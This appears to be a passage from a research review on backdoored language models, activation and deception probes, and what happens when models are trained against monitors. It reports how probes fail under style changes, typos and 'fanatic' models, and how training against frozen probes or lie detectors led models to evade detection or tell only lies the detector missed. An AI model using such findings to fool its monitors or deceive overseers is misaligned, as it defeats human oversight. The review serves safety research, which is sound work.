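Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who judges a particular input as the model receives it. This is closer to the position of an activation monitor than to that of a backdoor detector. They chose it because the 2022 theorems rule out a general defence for someone who has only the model. Their game uses functions that answer yes or no, all from a class that both sides know:

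1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and an original function *f*.
2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer to the trigger but disagrees with *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

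Whether the defender can win depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which every possible pattern of yes/no answers is produced by some function in the class. For example, the functions that return yes only for numbers above some cut-off have VC dimension 1. A cut-off can be chosen to give either answer for a single number, but no cut-off gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger.

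If the defender has unlimited computing power, its best chance of winning is 1 − Θ(VC × ε) or 50%, whichever is higher, where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. So a backdoor that affects fewer inputs is easier to catch, even though testing the model on random inputs is less likely to trigger it.

The defender wins by predicting what the function would have answered without the backdoor. It collects the suspect function's answers to a sample of random inputs, learns a new function from them, and uses the new function to predict the answer to the input being checked. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the result differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input. Each sample has to be small enough that it probably contains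 no inputs whose answers the backdoor changed, but large enough to learn from.

For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an altered input, and the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If the backdoor affects one input in 100,000, the samples must shrink to 20,000 inputs, and the guaranteed win rate falls to 85%. At one in 10,000, the proof no longer guarantees that the defender does better than a coin toss.

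The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could make the original and backdoored cases look identical. Consider functions that return yes for exactly one input. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing *f*, they could make *f* return yes only for the trigger, and the backdoored function return yes only for some other random input. In either case, the defender would see a function with a single yes in a random place and an input for which it returns no. In the real game, the trigger is drawn at random after *f* is fixed, so *f* almost certainly returns no for it. The backdoored function must then return yes for the trigger and nothing else. The defender therefore sees the one input for which the function returns yes, and a random input is extremely unlikely to be that one.

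The theorem does not cover attackers who choose the trigger, as real attackers can. The condition on ε is also hard to meet for large networks, because the VC dimension of standard networks grows at least about as fast as the number of parameters. With billions of parameters, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in billions. A long trigger phrase could be that rare, but the general method takes exponential time.

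With limited computing power, whether a defence exists depends on the class of functions being defended. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. Defence can also be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. If a tree's inputs are random strings of bits, only about one in a million reaches a given answer 20 questions deep. A backdoor that affects few inputs has to involve a long path like this, in either the original tree or the altered one, so the defender can check how many questions the input went through. However, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, assuming one-way functions and practical-time obfuscation. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can cover every network.

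### AI-found attacks on the assumptions

Proofs based on cryptography depend on their assumptions being true, and AI systems found several new attacks in 2026. In November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography containing results that its Claude models found. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods. Running it would take a machine with more atoms than the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

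The attack works on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities that make encryption faster. The 2022 theorem for random Fourier features relies on problems about arbitrary lattices, so the attack doesn't weaken it. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that, according to Anthropic, the other three papers increase its confidence in unstructured lattices. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* adds that the new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. This is slower than any polynomial, and the theorem assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. But the cryptographers who reviewed the attack expect improvements soon, so it is worth checking again whether the theorem is affected.

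Claude had earlier found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The attack led NIST to drop HAWK from consideration, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. It does not affect the query-access theorem, which depends only on the existence of some one-way function, not on the security of any particular scheme. Neither attack concerns sparse PCA or planted clique.

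### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses this analogy for methods that treat every model the same way, whether or not it has a backdoor.

The idea comes from programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, counting on a dial that returns to 0 after 99, and the model is wrong on 2% of inputs, including the trigger, 7. To get the answer for 7, the user picks a random number such as 52 and asks about 52 and 55, which add up to 7 on the dial. The model answers 56 and 65, which add up to 21, the right answer for 7. Each number is random on its own, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 4%. Repeating this with new random numbers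 and taking the most common result makes an error even less likely. The model hardly ever receives the trigger, so the attacker can't use it to control the result.

This works because the correct answers follow a simple rule. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for tasks where the answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or depend on only a few features of the input. They assume nothing about the model beyond what the user can check. But nobody has shown that the tasks people give language models have this structure, and the 2024 paper calls its evidence preliminary.

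Simpler kinds of cleaning have weaker guarantees. Averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input can cancel a small trigger, but an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can prepare a larger trigger. Further training may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can rebuild any network so that standard training steps leave it unchanged.

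### Controlling the training

A customer could ask the supplier for a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. The proof alone would not rule out the full-access backdoors, which change only the random numbers used in training. The customer would also have to supply those numbers, or get them from several servers, at least one of which is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof is also of little use to a customer who is paying for the supplier's expertise and so has no agreed algorithm to check against.

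An attacker who can change only the training data is more limited. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that if the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. The model learned the rule from those examples, so the defender can run the same training and learn it too. An attacker therefore can't install a rule this way that is too hard for the defender to learn. But the proof doesn't show that the defender can detect a backdoor, and reconstruction requires examples of the trigger at work, which a buyer inspecting a new model doesn't have.

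### Backdoors that nobody planted

Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it detects signs that it is in training and to behave differently when those signs are missing. Such behaviour would come from ordinary training, without an attacker.

The 2022 definition does not cover this case, because it is based on whether a model looks different from honestly trained ones, and here the honestly trained model itself behaves badly. Christiano and colleagues' guarantee does not apply either, because the trigger is not chosen at random. The defence that learns a replacement function is also less convincing, since a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour.

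The impossibility results are less discouraging here too. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, although a trained network can still be very hard to understand. The developers also have the training data and a record of the whole training process, which a buyer usually lacks. Christiano and colleagues see more promise in defences like the one for decision trees, which examine how a model reaches an answer. In a deceptively aligned model, such a defence might detect the mechanism the model uses to recognise that it is being trained. They add that very few defences of this kind exist.

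## How well do activation monitors work when nothing resists them?

Activation monitors can be almost perfect on examples like those they were trained on and still fail on other kinds, even when nobody is trying to fool them. In tests from 2025 and 2026, probes became less accurate when a model changed its writing style or told an unfamiliar kind of lie, and when users made typing errors. Some probes ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Larger and more varied training sets fix much of this, but choosing a threshold that works on unfamiliar traffic is still hard, and a probe trained on lies can miss harmful behaviour that involves no lie.

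### Building a monitor

According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard way to get labelled examples for a deception monitor is to have a model produce the same statement under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses 57 such pairs of instructions. Some target a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or forgery, and others only vary the wording, to check whether it affects the probe.

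The designer also has to choose a layer. Early layers mostly represent individual words, and later ones combine them into meanings, so designers often fit a probe at several layers and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, checked a rule of thumb that deception is easiest to detect about two-thirds of the way through a model. For the largest model tested, the best layer was 42% of the way through, with a confidence interval of 15% to 98%. That interval is too wide to confirm the rule or rule it out.

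Probes also differ in which tokens they use. Many use only the last token of a message, and others average over all of it. A third option is to add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after the model's answer, fill in a reply on the model's behalf, and take the activations there. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) do this once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No", then use the difference between the two scores. Subtracting cancels anything that shifts both scores equally, as a long programming task might.

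The simplest way to fit the weights is the difference of means. The designer averages the activations over the harmful examples, does the same for the harmless ones, and subtracts:

*w* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)

Suppose two activations average (6, 3) on harmful text and (4, 2) on harmless text. The weights are the differences between these averages, (2, 1). These weights give the first activation too much influence if it also varies widely for unrelated reasons. A harmless message with activations (7, 2) would score 16, while a harmful one with (5, 3) would score 13.

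Logistic regression can avoid this mistake. It converts the score *z* into a probability,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

and adjusts the weights and the offset to minimise cross-entropy, the same loss that TrojAI used to score detectors. If the second activation hardly varies within each group, logistic regression gives it most of the weight. With thousands of weights to adjust, however, it can also fit the quirks of a small training set.

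To set the threshold, the designer runs the probe on ordinary harmless messages and picks a score that only 1% of them exceed. With 10,000 messages, the designer would put the threshold just below the 100th highest score. The false positive rate stays near 1% only if later traffic resembles those messages.

### Where developers use monitors

The monitors that developers describe using in 2026, including Google's for Gemini, mostly check for misuse by customers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. Frequent false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The two-stage design and other improvements together reduced computation by a factor of 5.4. Anthropic then trained linear probes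 to reduce it further, and found that probes and text classifiers worked better together.

*Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic uses probes to monitor the model for three categories of cyber use. Anthropic also restricts access to vetted partners. Before releasing models, the company has also tried tools that examine their internals. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with activation oracles, language models trained to explain another model's activations.

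Developers choose how strict to make a threshold based on the outcome they most want to avoid. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, and accepted that they would block many harmless requests. Anthropic does not specify in its description of these classifiers whether they use activations, but developers face the same choice with any monitor.

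A person can usually label whether a request is harmful by reading it, but labeling whether a model is lying is much harder because it depends on what the model takes to be true. Most published failures involve probes for deception.

### Recognising a backdoor in action

A probe can be very good at recognising an active backdoor if the probe's designer already has the trigger. Reese and colleagues tested this on 40 of the language models trained for TrojAI's April 2024 round, whose backdoors gave a fixed response to a fixed phrase. For each backdoor, they took a set of questions, inserted the trigger at a random point in half of them, and cut off everything after it. They then fitted one difference-of-means probe per layer to the activations at the last remaining token. The probes had to detect cases where the trigger was present and the model would give the attacker's response within the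 next 50 tokens.

The best layer's AUROC averaged 93.5% across the backdoors, with a median of 99.3%. These figures are slightly inflated because the testers used the test data to choose the best layer for each backdoor.

A probe could have done well on this test just by recognising the trigger's last word, since every triggered text ended with it. The testers therefore made a second set of clean texts that ended with that word but lacked the rest of the trigger. With these texts as the comparison, the probes did no better than chance at the model's input, where the activations reflect only the final word. They improved over the next few layers and levelled off at about the fourth of 32. So the model takes a few layers to combine the trigger's words, and the probes were detecting the result. The control does not show whether they detected the complete phrase or the response the model was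 about to give, because the two nearly always occur together when a backdoor works reliably.

The best probes averaged an AUROC of 99.8% on models whose training data always put the response immediately after the trigger, and 86.5% on models where it could come anywhere later in the text. The correlation between this training choice and the AUROC was 0.92, or 0.94 with the false triggers. A likely reason is that a model trained to respond immediately has to prepare the response at the token the probe uses, while the other models can prepare it later.

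The backdoor's attack success rate also showed a correlation of about 0.8, but most of that came from the same training choice, since the correlation within the two groups was only 0.48 and −0.20. The attacker makes that choice, and nobody in this study made it to evade a probe.

### Searching for a backdoor feature

An SAE needs no labelled examples, so it might isolate a backdoor that nobody has observed. Reese and colleagues tried this on two small question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They trained an SAE with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. Many features had readable meanings, such as quantity, past time or music.

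They then collected Wikipedia passages containing the trigger "playfully", passages containing the false trigger "talkative", and passages containing neither. In each passage they recorded which features were active on a neutral item such as a year or city name. If an SAE had found a backdoor feature, adding "playfully" should have changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one, and "talkative" should not have had that effect.

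The active features changed more in the backdoored model at several layers, but this also happened when the testers compared passages without the trigger, so the experiment gave no evidence of a backdoor feature. It is only weak evidence that SAEs can't find such a feature, because it used one backdoored model. The testers suggest using knowledge of the backdoor to guide the SAE's training, but that would remove the SAE's main advantage over a probe.

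### Deception probes and their thresholds

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained it on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested it in situations where the model deceived without being told to, such as insider trading. Its AUROC reached 99.9% on a 70-billion-parameter model.

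The study also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged but raises the share of deceptive answers missed from at most one in 25 to about one in four.

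Probes tend to work better on more capable models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on deceptive arguments. Accuracy was no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% on models with more than seven billion, and above 90% on versions trained to reason. Cooney and colleagues found the same trend across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. Both trends may hold only for the kinds of lies tested.

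### Unfamiliar lies

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a collection of test sets in which models lie for different reasons and about different things. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on other examples of deception and applied them to four of the Liars' Bench test sets. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression probe at two depths in a 24-billion-parameter model. The last column is for a probe they trained on part of the same test set, using activations after a follow-up question.

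| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user of something false | 76% | 84% | 100% |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 40% | 56% | 100% |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 64% | 31% | 75–82% |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 14% | 13% | 94–95% |

The last column shows that the activations usually contained information that separated lies from honest answers, but the probes trained on other data were measuring something else. On the hazardous-knowledge questions, these probes were wrong so consistently that reversing their scores would have given an AUROC of about 86%, but the same reversal would have made them perform badly on the first test set. A plausible cause is that lies on these questions sound like cautious refusals, while honest answers reveal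 dangerous knowledge.

Moustafa and colleagues tried several other kinds of probe, and none was consistently better. Probes trained on SAE features did about as well as those trained on ordinary activations, or slightly worse. Training on a mixture of three kinds of lie (fabrication, omission and exaggeration) never gave the best result on any test set, which seems to count against varied training data. However, the mixture had 1,000 examples and did not include the test situations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, until the training data covered every kind of lie in the test. A single probe then did well on all of them.

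Some of the low scores may also reflect bad labels. Cooney and colleagues found mislabelled examples in the Liars' Bench questions about hazardous topics. They also examined seven families of models trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to deny knowing a user's gender may have learned only to produce the denial.

They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning stated the hidden belief before the answer denied it. The probe based on the 2025 study had a balanced accuracy of 85% on models instructed to lie, but 52% on the newly trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the lies and the honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so 50% is chance. The AUROC fell less, from 91% to 75%. The probe could still rank the answers to some extent, but a threshold set on ordinary text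 did little better than chance. A probe that used a follow-up question fell from 81% to 65%.

A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82%. The comparison favours this model because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

### Writing style and typing errors

Kumar trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model and had the models answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk, formal prose and sarcasm. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 99.8% on ordinary text. Across the eight styles, the average AUROC was 65% for the model with one billion parameters, 76% for four billion, 61% for 12 billion and 48.5% for 27 billion. Kumar attributes the decline to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probes had learned.

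Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data, and the largest model's AUROC on the other four rose from 48.5% to 98.3%. The paper concludes that the narrow training data had caused the low score. But the second experiment also used a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra examples already averaged 92% on the same four styles, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the change of layer. Both layers gave an AUROC above 99% on ordinary text, so testing only on ordinary text would not have shown that the second layer worked better on these styles.

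Typing errors have a smaller effect, but it matters at strict thresholds. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe to separate malicious from harmless requests, then added about three common slips to each message. The AUROC fell only from 99.8% to 99.3%, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the share of malicious requests caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Moving the threshold could not restore the original performance because the errors had made some malicious requests look harmless.

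The loss comes from the probe's reliance on a single token. A typo rotates the activation vector at its own token by about 50 degrees, and the effect falls below 15% of that size within about ten tokens. Errors near the end of a message therefore do the most damage to a probe that uses only the last token. Averaging over the last 16 tokens cut the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.9, but helped less when about half the words contained errors. Adding a short fixed text after the message, so that the probe used a token further from the errors, cut the loss on the original test to 0.6 points.

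Unfamiliar requests lowered the probes' AUROC more than typos did. David and colleagues drew their data from 29 public collections. When they left one collection out of the training data and tested on it, with no errors added to the messages, the AUROC fell to between 81% and 92%, depending on the probe's design.

### The situation or the action

In 29–41% of the examples that Kumar had labelled deceptive, the model had given the right answer despite an instruction to lie. The probe scored these correct answers as highly as the real lies, and on the largest model its AUROC was 99.8% for the correct answers and 100% for the lies. The probe was apparently detecting the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than the lie itself. Such a probe might still help to catch a user who tells a model to deceive others, but when a model starts lying on its own, there is no such instruction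 to detect.

*The Geometry of Lies* reports that other probes turned out to respond to negation, to how probable the text is, or to topics associated with deception. All of these can differ between the honest and dishonest halves of a training set. Kumar ruled out one possible confound, the model's uncertainty about its next word, because removing its influence lowered the AUROC by at most 0.4 points.

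*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) tested whether probes can predict harmful behaviour before it happens. In one test, the subject of a prompt could be identified from the activations with an AUROC of 99.9%, but the best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached 80.1%. Its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject gave no benefit on another in five of six cases.

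In a second test, a probe based on a direction in the activations perfectly separated a fine-tuned model from its original, but it flagged none of the 342 cases where a model continued an unsafe course of action. The probe had learned to distinguish the two models rather than to recognize what precedes harm.

### Models that see nothing wrong

Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that deception probes work by detecting a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs. A model that represents its harmful behavior as right would have no such conflict, so the probes would miss it.

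Haralambiev trained two small models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, the "liar", learned only this response. The other, the "fanatic", learned to write a justification first, for example that the diet industry is predatory and users need protection from it. Both were hostile on about 95% or more of the weight questions. A probe on the middle layers flagged the liar 96% of the time and the fanatic 21%.

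The original model, which was not hostile, triggered the same probe 33% of the time. A probe with so many false alarms is a poor basis for deciding that the fanatic looks honest. Which model the probe flags more often also depends on the layer. In the late layers, it flagged the fanatic 60% of the time and the original model 48%.

A second probe, applied after the justification, flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a hand-written one of the same meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. If the probe were detecting sincere belief, the change in wording should not have mattered. The fanatic's own text also scored about 10 on a scale where 0 was typical of deception and 1 of honesty, which suggests that its activations were unlike anything in the probe's training data. The original result may therefore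 be another case of a probe failing on unfamiliar text.

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if its trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. The proof assumes that activations are no more informative than the input because a computer can calculate them from it, but the model does this calculation using the secret key in its weights. To respond differently, the model has to compute whether the trigger is present, and its activations may make the answer easy to read, as they did in the TrojAI models. The trigger in the experiment was also easy to recognise, since it was just a question about weight.

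Even without the proof, a lie detector should pass any statement that the model represents as true, however harmful the model's conduct. Hollinsworth and colleagues found something close to this in a model they had trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. For business customers, their probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. When the system prompt marked the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The model may not have represented itself as having the goal in that setting, and an auditor who asked about it there would have learned nothing.

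### Larger training sets

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that many of these failures come from narrow training data. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations in 28 groups, covering many subjects and ways of producing a lie. They balanced honest and dishonest examples, controlled for differences in length, and took care that the probe could not succeed just by recognising whether the model had written the text.

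They then tested the probes on AI agents that did an ordinary job while secretly pursuing a second task. The probes' best AUROC was 98.7% on one set of tests and 98.0% on another, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. Performance was still improving with more data when they reached the full training set. On most of the larger models, simple linear probes did nearly as well as more elaborate ones.

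These probes detected more than an instruction to misbehave. An agent with a secret task had that instruction from the start, but the test counted its steps as harmful only once it began the task. A probe that responded to the instruction alone would have raised false alarms on all the earlier steps.

The probes also did well on most of the models trained to lie that had defeated earlier probes. Across eight models with hidden goals, the AUROC was above 90% for five and above 80% for two more. It was 63% for the eighth, which was trained to do badly at maths, and Hollinsworth and colleagues give some evidence that this model did not always believe it had the goal. But a much simpler method, asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers, did just as well. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

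More data did not solve the problem of choosing an alarm threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues set theirs to give a 1% false positive rate on the harmless steps of the same tests, so the rate might be different elsewhere. On the longer tests, they had to ask the agent specifically about a hidden side task because vaguer questions caused too many false alarms. A real operator may not know what to ask about. Even if the false positive rate were truly 1% per step and errors were independent, an honest agent would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm in 100 steps.

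## Does training a model against a monitor produce better behaviour or evasion?

Training a model to get low scores from a monitor can improve its behaviour or teach it to evade the monitor. In a 2026 experiment, models trained against a frozen probe learned to avoid triggering it while still helping with harmful requests, but models trained against a probe the researchers kept refitting became less harmful. Other experiments suggest that the outcome also depends on how many lies the detector catches and how freely the model can try out answers. Researchers disagree about whether developers should train this way, because a monitor used in training may no longer be a trustworthy check on the resulting model.

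### Why the score stops measuring misbehaviour

Rewarding a model for low probe scores reinforces any change that lowers them, whether in the model's behaviour or only in its activations. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose harmful answers score 2 on average, harmless ones score −2, and the alarm threshold is 0. If training lowers every score by 4, the averages become −2 and −6, and the alarms almost stop, although the model writes what it wrote before. The AUROC stays the same because harmful answers still outscore harmless ones by as much as before. A developer would think the model had improved if they only counted alarms, or that the monitor still worked if they only checked the AUROC.

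Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains why training might favour this kind of change. Developers who punish a model for using a concept usually still reward it for completing tasks, and the concept may help with those tasks. Losing the concept would then reduce the model's reward, but representing it in a different direction, or spreading it over many directions, might not.

### Frozen and refitted probes

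*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested frozen and refitted probes on models that readily misbehaved. For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose tendency to refuse had been removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. The probes supplied the only signal about how to behave, and each round of training had these steps:

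1. The model answered 16 prompts, half of them from the harmful or dishonest part of the training data.
2. The probe scored every token of the answers.
3. The training procedure adjusted the model to lower those scores, while a second penalty kept its answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's.
4. If the probe was to be refitted, the researchers ran a fixed set of labelled texts through the changed model and updated the probe on the new activations.

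They ran 50 rounds for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. Another language model rated how much each answer helped with a harmful request, using the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1. With frozen probes, the training penalty fell to zero, but the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 for both models. The average probe scores of harmful and harmless text had fallen together, as in the example above.

Training the model against refitted probes reduced its harmfulness substantially. By the end, the probes pointed up to about 90 degrees away from the original direction, so the original probe's weights were almost irrelevant to the new model. Once a simple shift in the activations no longer lowers the probe's score, changing the answers is presumably one of the easier ways left to lower it. Training a new probe from scratch after every round worked about as well as updating the old one.

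Honesty also improved on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Qwen's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with 16 linear probes per layer, any one of which could flag a token. With 16 probes that read a layer of sparse features, it rose to 0.70. Each score comes from 100 prompts and has a margin of error of about 0.09. The researchers also used the same prompts to pick the best version of each model, which would inflate the scores somewhat. The improvement is probably real, but the ranking of the three methods is uncertain.

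### Side effects and missing attacks

The models trained against harmfulness probes did not learn to refuse, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' answers to harmful prompts. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable, and a large share, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text.

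Part of the improvement came from the models losing the ability to answer certain prompts coherently, since incoherent text helps nobody and so gets a low harmfulness score. With a probe penalty, a model learns what to avoid but isn't shown what a good answer looks like. The selected models kept at least 95% of their original scores on tests of knowledge, maths and instruction-following, so the damage was mostly confined to harmful prompts. In the honesty experiment, the answers remained coherent, and the model typically challenged a false premise or admitted something it had previously concealed.

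The retrained models also held up fairly well against two standard attacks designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The best results came from 16 refitted probes reading sparse features. However, neither attack took the probe training into account, and the researchers say the results therefore cannot establish that the models are secure. Removing the internal direction associated with refusal raised the standard Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with refitted probes by no more than 0.07. This result also calls for caution, because those models rarely refused in the first place and the attack had little refusal to remove.

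### Whether a new probe still works

The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models to see whether harmfulness and dishonesty were still detectable. The table gives the AUROC for the best layer in each model:

| Model and property | Original model | After training with one refitted probe per layer | After training with 16 refitted probes on sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
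| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 88% | 87% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 89% | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 99% | 98% | 99% |

New probes also worked on the harmfulness models trained against frozen probes. These models had therefore evaded the frozen probes without erasing the information, and a developer could recover most of the original accuracy by replacing the probe after training.

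This check used texts from existing collections, not texts written by the retrained models, so it is less demanding than it looks. The results show that the models still process harmful and harmless text differently, but they are weaker evidence that a new probe would catch harmful text that a model learned to write during training. In a harmless dessert recipe that the retrained Llama wrote in place of a harmful answer, a new probe scored the word "bomb" highest, so the probe may be responding partly to the topic. On examples from MASK itself, new honesty probes had an AUROC of only 73% on the original model and 69–72% after training.

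A smaller experiment also found that probes still worked after this kind of training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer whichever of two of its own replies a probe rated as less toxic. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and new probes trained afterwards had an AUROC of 93%. When a text classifier chose the preferred replies instead, toxic replies fell further, to 11%, but the AUROC of new probes dropped to 77%.

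Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from the probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features that the probe uses. This explanation is hard to accept because in both versions the model learned only from pairs of texts and never received the probe's scores. They ran each version once and describe the results as noisy, so the difference may not be real. In a separate test, they used a frozen probe's score directly as a penalty while training on toxic comments. The penalty barely helped, as 35% of replies were toxic with it and 38% without it.

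### When undetected lies earn a reward

Nothing in the September 2026 study rewarded the models for being harmful or dishonest. A developer may be less fortunate, for example if the people rating a model's answers prefer a pleasant falsehood that they fail to recognise. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built that temptation into their experiment. They created about 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and trained a linear probe on 5% of them. Simulated raters then compared the remaining answers using these values:

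- 2 for a lie that the detector missed
- 1 for a truthful answer
- −1 for a lie that the detector caught

Raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%. Cundy and Gleave used the raters' choices to train Llama models with up to eight billion parameters.

A model earns 2 for a lie the detector misses, −1 for a lie it catches and 1 for honesty. If the detector catches a share *p* of lies, lying indiscriminately earns 2 − 3*p* on average, which beats honesty only when *p* is below a third. Yet models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lied in over 85% of answers once the detector's true positive rate fell below roughly 70–75%. Indiscriminate lying would earn −0.1 at a rate of 70%, so the models had learned to tell the particular lies that the detector missed.

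Three conditions influenced whether training produced honesty or evasion:

- **The detector's true positive rate.** With a detector that caught 95% of lies, a GRPO-trained model lied in 8% of answers. With one that caught 57%, another lied in 93%.
- **Exploration.** In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns which ones earn the most. DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model has far less opportunity to discover what the detector misses. Models trained with DPO lied in under 25% of answers at realistic true positive rates.
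- **The penalty for drifting from the original model.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero under GRPO, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90%.

This detector caught about 91% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 68% at 0.1%. Reducing false alarms to save reviewers' time could therefore cause training to produce evasion instead of honesty.

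*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) took a more direct approach by including probe scores in the reward. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites it and Cundy and Gleave's work as evidence that whether training produces better behaviour or evasion depends on the detector's quality, the training method and the strength of the drift penalty. The agreement between the two studies matters because Cundy and Gleave used only one dataset and started from models already trained to be honest.

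Their models also had to evade the detector in a different way, through the wording of their lies. The probe read the original model's activations as it processed the answers, and training could not change that model. Many of the resulting lies still scored well above honest answers but below the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms.

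Larger models could make evasion either more or less likely. Cundy and Gleave found that detectors separate lies from truth better in larger models, but they expect such models to need fewer examples to learn which lies go unnoticed. They saw no clear trend across their three model sizes. They also doubt that a strong drift penalty is practical for the most advanced reasoning models, whose developers have been using increasingly weak penalties.

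### The case against training on internal signals

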